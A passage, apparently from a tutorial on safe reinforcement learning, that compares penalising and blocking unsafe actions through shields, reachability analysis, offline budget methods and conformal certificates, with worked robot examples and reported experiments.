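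The reward and cost functions were designed to apply to every patient, but patients' bodies responded differently to the same dose, so a policy that suited the training patient could be wrong for another. The constraints limit an average cost and don't forbid anything outright, so the study doesn't directly test a ban. Training on one patient is also a severe test, and the researchers lengthened the episodes from one day in training to seven at evaluation, which may account for part of the decline.

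A policy trained on many patients might do better, and so might one that adapts to each patient. But an agent that adapts by trial and error could harm the patient before it learns the right dose, and Kwon and colleagues note that medical ethics rules this out.

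## Blocking unsafe actions instead of penalising them

A penalty leaves every action available but makes some of them not worth taking. A designer who controls the robot's software as well as its rewards can instead remove the dangerous actions. If the delivery robot can't enter the corridor, it takes the long way, which earns a reward of 6, the most of any remaining route.

If the corridor is removed, the designer doesn't have to decide how large a penalty to set for accidents. That penalty would have to grow as accidents got rarer, but removing the corridor works equally well however rare they are.

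Blocking every unsafe action also makes every policy safe, including that of a half-trained or partly random robot, which may still enter a penalised corridor occasionally, however large the penalty. Blocking need not reduce the task reward. If the designer removes only the actions that lead out of the viability kernel (the states from which the robot can still avoid failure for ever), the best remaining policy is the best safe policy, as it is under a large enough penalty.

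Blocking unsafe actions, however, requires the designer to know more in advance than penalising them does. A designer can penalise collisions without knowing what causes them, because the learning algorithm can discover that from experience. To block an action, the designer must know that it is dangerous before the robot takes it.

### Computing a shield

A shield is a program that checks an agent's actions and lets through only those that keep to a specification. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, describe the usual way to build one:

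1. The designer writes the constraint in a temporal logic and states which quantities the agent controls and which the environment controls.
2. A synthesis program treats the agent and the environment as players in a game. On each turn the environment moves and the agent replies.
3. The program looks for replies that satisfy the constraint whatever the environment does. For a "never" constraint, it can find them with the backward search from failure.
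4. While the agent runs, the shield checks each action the agent proposes and steps in only if the action would break the specification.

The braking robot can hold its speed or brake, and the backward search has already found the lost states. The shield blocks the robot from holding its speed wherever that would lead to one of them.

| Speed (metres per step) | Robot must brake at gaps of | Robot may choose from |
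|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 to 6 metres | 7 metres |
| 2 | 2 or 3 metres | 4 metres |
| 1 | 1 metre | 2 metres |

The shield removes every action that has any chance of leading to a lost state, so it closes the corridor whether accidents are common or rare. If a camera showed exactly how each trip would turn out, the shield could open the corridor for the seven trips in ten that are clean. For rules that depend on the past, such as the ban on entering the clean room after the contaminated store, the shield needs the same extra memory as a reward function.

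An agent may not learn to stop proposing unsafe actions if a shield replaces them. Suppose the shield sends the robot the long way whenever it proposes the corridor. The robot earns 6 whichever route it proposes, so it has no reason to stop proposing the corridor, and it may go in if somebody switches the shield off. Subtracting any positive amount of reward for each replaced action fixes this, because proposing the corridor then earns less than proposing the long way.

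### When no shield exists

Sometimes the synthesis program reports that no shield can guarantee the constraint. Rodríguez and colleagues developed a way to explain why. In their simplest example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step, the agent replies with a whole number y, and there are two rules:

- If x is below 2, then y must be above 1 at the next step.
- If x is 2 or more, then y must be below x at the same step.

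The agent can follow either rule separately. But if the environment plays 1 and then 2, the agent can't follow both, because its second number would have to be a whole number strictly between 1 and 2.

Their program finds such sequences by searching one step ahead, then two, and so on. It first looks for a fixed list of environment moves that defeats the agent whatever it does. Some specifications fail only against an environment that reacts to the agent, so the program can also search for moves that depend on the agent's earlier actions. This second search is complete, meaning that if a safety specification has no shield, searching some finite number of steps ahead is enough to show it.

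The complete search is also much slower. Rodríguez and colleagues tested eight industrial specifications, each in an original and a modified version. Their faster method searched for fixed lists of up to 100 moves in 8 to 14 seconds, after a few seconds of preparation. Searching for reactive moves at most 10 steps ahead took 6 to 90 minutes.

An explanation can show the designer which assumption to change. In another of their examples, a drone has to avoid obstacles in the wind. One explanation shows wind so strong that the drone crashes whatever it does. Another shows the wind pushing the drone one way and then suddenly reversing. A designer who thinks such reversals unrealistic can exclude them from the model and try again. The new shield's guarantee holds only if the wind doesn't reverse like that.

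In the delivery example where every remaining route carries some risk, the explanation has a single step, in which the robot sets off and an accident happens. If the risk is real, the designer has no unrealistic assumption to remove.

### The worst moment of a trajectory

The backward search for the braking robot goes through a finite list of states, but real speeds and distances vary continuously. Synthesis programs can build shields for continuous quantities too, but control engineers often use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which gives each state a number instead of a verdict. It starts from a function h(s) that is positive if the state s violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the safety value V(s) as the highest h the agent will ever reach from s if it behaves as safely as possible.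 In a deterministic environment, this value satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = max{ h(s), minₐ V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows s under action a. The worst moment is either now or later, and the agent chooses the action that makes the later part least bad. The states with V(s) ≤ 0 form the viability kernel.

For the braking robot, let h be 1 minus the gap in metres, so h is 1 after a collision and at most 0 before it. At speed 3 and a gap of 4 metres, the robot can brake to a stop 1 metre from the person, so V is 0. At the same speed and a gap of 3 metres, it can't avoid a collision, so V is 1, although h is still −2.

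A sum of rewards doesn't measure how dangerous a path's worst moment is. Suppose a robot can take two paths past a person. The gaps on the first are 5, 5, 0, 5 and 5 metres, and the gap on the second is always 2 metres. If the reward is the size of the gap, the first path earns 20 and the second earns 10, even though the first includes a collision. The second path is better if we compare their smallest gaps. Yu and colleagues make this objection to limits on average cost, which spread the danger of one moment over the whole trajectory.

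The objection is weaker against a plain ban. If each collision counts as 1 and the total must be 0, the same trajectories are safe whether they are judged by the sum or by the worst moment. The safety value is still more informative, because it changes with the size of the gap, while the collision count stays at 0 until there is a crash.

A sum of rewards can also match the worst value of h in a history if the state includes the highest h so far. Whenever h exceeds that record, the designer subtracts the amount of the increase from the reward. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) need a similar memory in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, where an agent has to reach a target and also keep its worst penalty low. In one example, a robot must never touch a fire and should avoid stepping on a banana peel unless it has to in order to reach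 its target. At one junction, the right action depends on whether the robot has already reached the target, which its position alone doesn't show.

They also point out a flaw in the simpler goal of reaching a target without hitting anything on the way. An agent can achieve it by arriving in a state from which it will inevitably crash later. They fix this by capping the reward for reaching the target at the best safety value still achievable from there. A delivery robot that passed the desk at full speed, two metres from a person, would get no credit for arriving.

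Learning algorithms usually work with a discounted version of the safety equation. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, use

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{ h(s), minₐ V(s′) },

which approaches the original as γ approaches 1. The discounted value can never be higher than the true one, so any mistake it makes about safety is in the dangerous direction. For the braking robot at speed 3 and a gap of 3 metres, it gives 0.61 with γ at 0.9, which correctly marks the state as lost. With γ at 0.5 it gives −0.75, which marks the state as safe. In this example, any discount factor below about 0.73 makes that mistake.

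### Learning the safe set and the task together

An agent that only minimises its safety value may never do its job. The delivery robot, for example, could get the best possible safety value by staying as far from people as it can. Yu and colleagues therefore train one policy whose objective depends on the starting state. From states in the viability kernel, the policy should earn as much task reward as possible while keeping the safety value at or below zero. From lost states, where violation is inevitable, it should keep the worst violation as small as possible.

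The algorithm repeatedly updates four neural networks. The first estimates future task reward, and the second estimates the safety value of the current policy. The third is the policy, which is trained to increase the task reward minus λ(s) times the safety value. The fourth produces the multiplier λ(s), which rises in states where the safety value is positive and falls where it is negative. In lost states the safety value is always positive, so the multiplier climbs to a cap and the task reward no longer affects the policy there.

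This method penalises the worst moment, using a separate, adjustable multiplier for each state. It doesn't block actions, so its guarantee is weaker than a shield's. Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy under conditions that include finitely many states and a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. They acknowledge that it can violate the constraint during training, and that it commits more violations early on because it explores the edge of the safe set.

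In one test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle that went above and below its permitted band of altitudes. Over five training runs, the drone learned with this method to stay inside the band and follow the circle closely where it could. Two comparison methods, a fixed penalty and an adjusted multiplier on average cost, earned more reward but let the drone leave the band. The test used only one coefficient for the fixed penalty, which may simply have been too small.

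A control barrier function limits how fast h may rise, so the safe set doesn't have to be learned. In the version that Yu and colleagues tested, the limit is h's distance below zero multiplied by μ, which the designer sets between 0 and 1. With μ at 0.5, this rule rejects the braking robot's state at a speed of 3 and a gap of 4 metres, because the gap may shrink by only 1.5 metres and even braking shrinks it by 2. However, the robot could still have stopped in time. With μ at 0.9, the rule lets the robot hold a speed of 3 at a gap of 5 metres, after which it can't stop in time. A function that took speed into account would do better, but someone would have to design it. In the drone test, the drone using the barrier method never left the permitted band, but it flew horizontally instead of following the circle.

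Li and colleagues address a different weakness, which arises when the safe actions in a state fall into separate groups, such as steering left or right round an obstacle. Many policies choose one preferred action and add random noise, so they may settle on a poor option or average the two and drive straight ahead. Li and colleagues use a diffusion policy, which can represent both groups. It starts from a random action and refines it in five steps. In states that the learned safety value marks as viable, training guides the refinement towards higher-reward actions among those marked safe. In other states, it guides the refinement towards actions that make the worst safety violation less severe.

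The experiments compared this method with others on two simulated robots that had to stay below a speed limit. The results give the number of steps over the limit per episode, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy with reachability | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
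| Multiplier on average cost (CAL) | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |

With Yu and colleagues' method, the cheetah exceeded the speed limit at almost every step in two of the five runs. A learned safe set can therefore fail badly even though the constraint is meant to hold at every step.

Li and colleagues show how to allow for such errors. If the learned safety values are never wrong by more than ε, an agent that treats a state as safe only when its value is at most −ε will never mistake a lost state for a safe one. For example, if the braking robot's estimates could be wrong by a metre, it would require a gap of 5 metres instead of 4 at speed 3. But nobody has a general way to calculate ε for a neural network, and Li and colleagues use a threshold of zero in their own experiments. The theory also assumes deterministic dynamics.

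### Working from recorded data

Sometimes the designer has neither a model nor a safe place to experiment. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) consider ships in the Singapore Strait, where trial and error is too dangerous but years of tracking data are available. Their method learns from such data and limits expected cost, so it can enforce cost budgets as well as outright bans.

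It first estimates Q(s, a), the lowest expected future cost the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s, and V(s), the lowest it can achieve from s. If the remaining budget is δ, the method rules out every action with Q(s, a) above δ. After each step, the new budget is

δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a)) / γ.

In each new state, the agent receives enough budget to cover the lowest achievable cost from that state, plus whatever it had to spare. Any policy that follows this rule provably stays within the original budget on average.

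When outcomes are random, the rule can be stricter than necessary. Suppose the delivery robot makes two trips with a budget of 0.51 expected accidents and no discounting. It may take the corridor first, which uses 0.3 of the budget. That leaves 0.21 for the second trip whether or not the first one had an accident, so the robot must then go the long way and earns 16 in total. McMahan's method of dividing the budget among outcomes would let it use the corridor again if the first trip had no accident, and earn 18.8 on average within the same budget.

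The method kept its average cost within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks and outperformed all four main comparison methods on 16 of them. However, the version that learns from data doesn't check actions while the agent runs. It trains on recorded actions paired with budgets large enough to cover them, and relies on the policy to stay close to its training data.

The ship test used about two years of tracking data. In the most congested scenarios, expert captains had a close-encounter rate of 30%, with a close encounter defined as coming within 555 metres of another ship. The learned policy reduced this to 26% and reached its destination 88% of the time. One comparison method reduced the rate to 11%, but its ships never reached their destinations. The learned policy's 4-point improvement over the captains is small, only slightly more than the variation of about 3 points between training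 runs. It was also measured in a simulation where the other ships replayed their recorded routes without reacting.

### Certifying a policy when the dynamics are unknown

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, also start without a model, but they can collect new trajectories. They train a policy together with a neural network that predicts the next state, then certify the policy for a limited number of steps:

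1. Run the policy from 1,000 random starting points and record how far each real trajectory strays from the prediction.
2. Choose error margins wide enough that a new trajectory has at least a 90% chance of staying inside them at every step. This technique is called conformal prediction.
3. From 2,000 new starting points, check whether the predicted path, widened by the margins, avoids every unsafe state.

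If α is the 10% chance of leaving the margins, N is the number of starting points checked and δ is a further error allowance, their theorem gives this lower bound on the probability of staying safe:

(share of starting points that pass − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

With their settings of α = 0.1, N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound can't exceed 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.83, even if every starting point passes. Better settings would raise the bound, but with n recorded trajectories the standard method can't use an α below 1/(n + 1), so no finite amount of data brings the certified risk to zero. The theorem also assumes that the 90% holds from each starting point separately, but conformal prediction normally guarantees it only on average over starting points. Correcting for this makes little difference when nearly all the starting points pass.

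They tested the method in seven settings against five other algorithms. For balancing a pole on a cart, none of the other algorithms had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second), while theirs lasted at least 50. With drones, two of the other algorithms had guarantees about as long, but only because their drones hardly moved. On the simulated cheetah, two of the others got more reward but had weaker safety guarantees.

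The certificate applies to a finished policy and doesn't block individual actions. It also assumes that future trajectories come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so a certificate based on data from a quiet week is weak evidence of how the policy will behave in a busy one.

### Comparing the two approaches

In the table below, blocking means using a shield computed from a model, since the learned methods give weaker guarantees.

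| | Penalising | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | Which histories are bad, and how improbable an accident could be | Which actions could lead to a bad history |
| The model leaves out a possible accident | A penalty may be missing or too small | The shield may allow the dangerous action every time |
| The model includes an impossible accident | An unnecessary penalty has no effect | The shield may block safe actions or leave none |
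| During training | The agent usually has to commit violations to learn from them | The agent stays safe if the model is right |
| Task reward, if training succeeds | That of the best safe policy | The same, if the shield blocks only what it must |

Both approaches can miss the roof route. The designer saw no reason to penalise it because the door is locked in their model, and a shield computed from that model would not block it for the same reason. Blocking the route by hand would be as dependable as penalising it.

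Wrong probabilities in the model don't affect the shield as long as the model includes the right outcomes, but they may make a penalty too small. A penalty can still work when the model omits an outcome. If the designer forgets that wet floors cause skids but penalises every collision, the robot can still learn to slow down on wet floors. A shield computed without skids would let it drive at full speed there, even where it could skid into people.

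The experimental evidence is mixed. In Yun and colleagues' test on a wheeled vehicle, described earlier, blocking unsafe actions was as safe as a large penalty and let the vehicle follow its path more closely.

*Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports results that favour penalties. Simulated aircraft had to avoid collisions and reach a target region. The reward was the share of time they used an experimental controller instead of a safer one. The researchers calculated the penalty in advance from the highest reward, the discount factor and the episode length. They compared a standard learning algorithm using this penalty with constrained policy optimisation, which limits expected cost and tries to keep violations low during training. The table gives the best policy from each method.

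| Task | Penalty: success | Penalty: reward | Constrained: success | Constrained: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a leader | 100% | 53% | 100% | 41% |
| Follow a leader past obstacles | 100% | 89% | 0% | 24% |
| Two aircraft share a target | 100% | 59% | 12% | 23% |

The penalty method did better than the constrained algorithm on every task, but the constrained algorithm trained for only about 2 million steps, against 8 million, because each step took more computation. The constrained algorithm also isn't a shield, so the result doesn't show that penalties work better than blocking. The penalty wasn't enough by itself either, since a second learning algorithm with the same penalty never succeeded on the third task because it never sent the aircraft to the target. Zeitler and colleagues did not restrict violations during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in an occupied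 building.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the designer knows about reachable histories and where the agent can train.

| What the designer can assume | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| One identifiable action is dangerous, such as using the roof | Block that action by hand, or penalise it directly |
| The model lists every possible transition, and a safe policy exists | A shield |
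| Motion is continuous and predictable, and the designer can measure the distance from danger | Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with a safety margin if a network learns the values |
| The causes of violations are unknown, but sensors detect them and the agent can train in a simulator | A penalty well above the calculated threshold |
| Only past records are available, and the limit is on average cost | Budget-conditioned reachability |
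| The dynamics are unknown, but the designer can record many runs under stable conditions | A conformal certificate for a limited number of steps |
| Every policy carries some risk | A finite penalty or a limit on the probability of harm, since no shield exists |

A designer can also combine a shield with penalties. The shield can block the dangers that the model includes, and penalties on every detectable violation give the agent a reason to avoid the dangers that the model omits.
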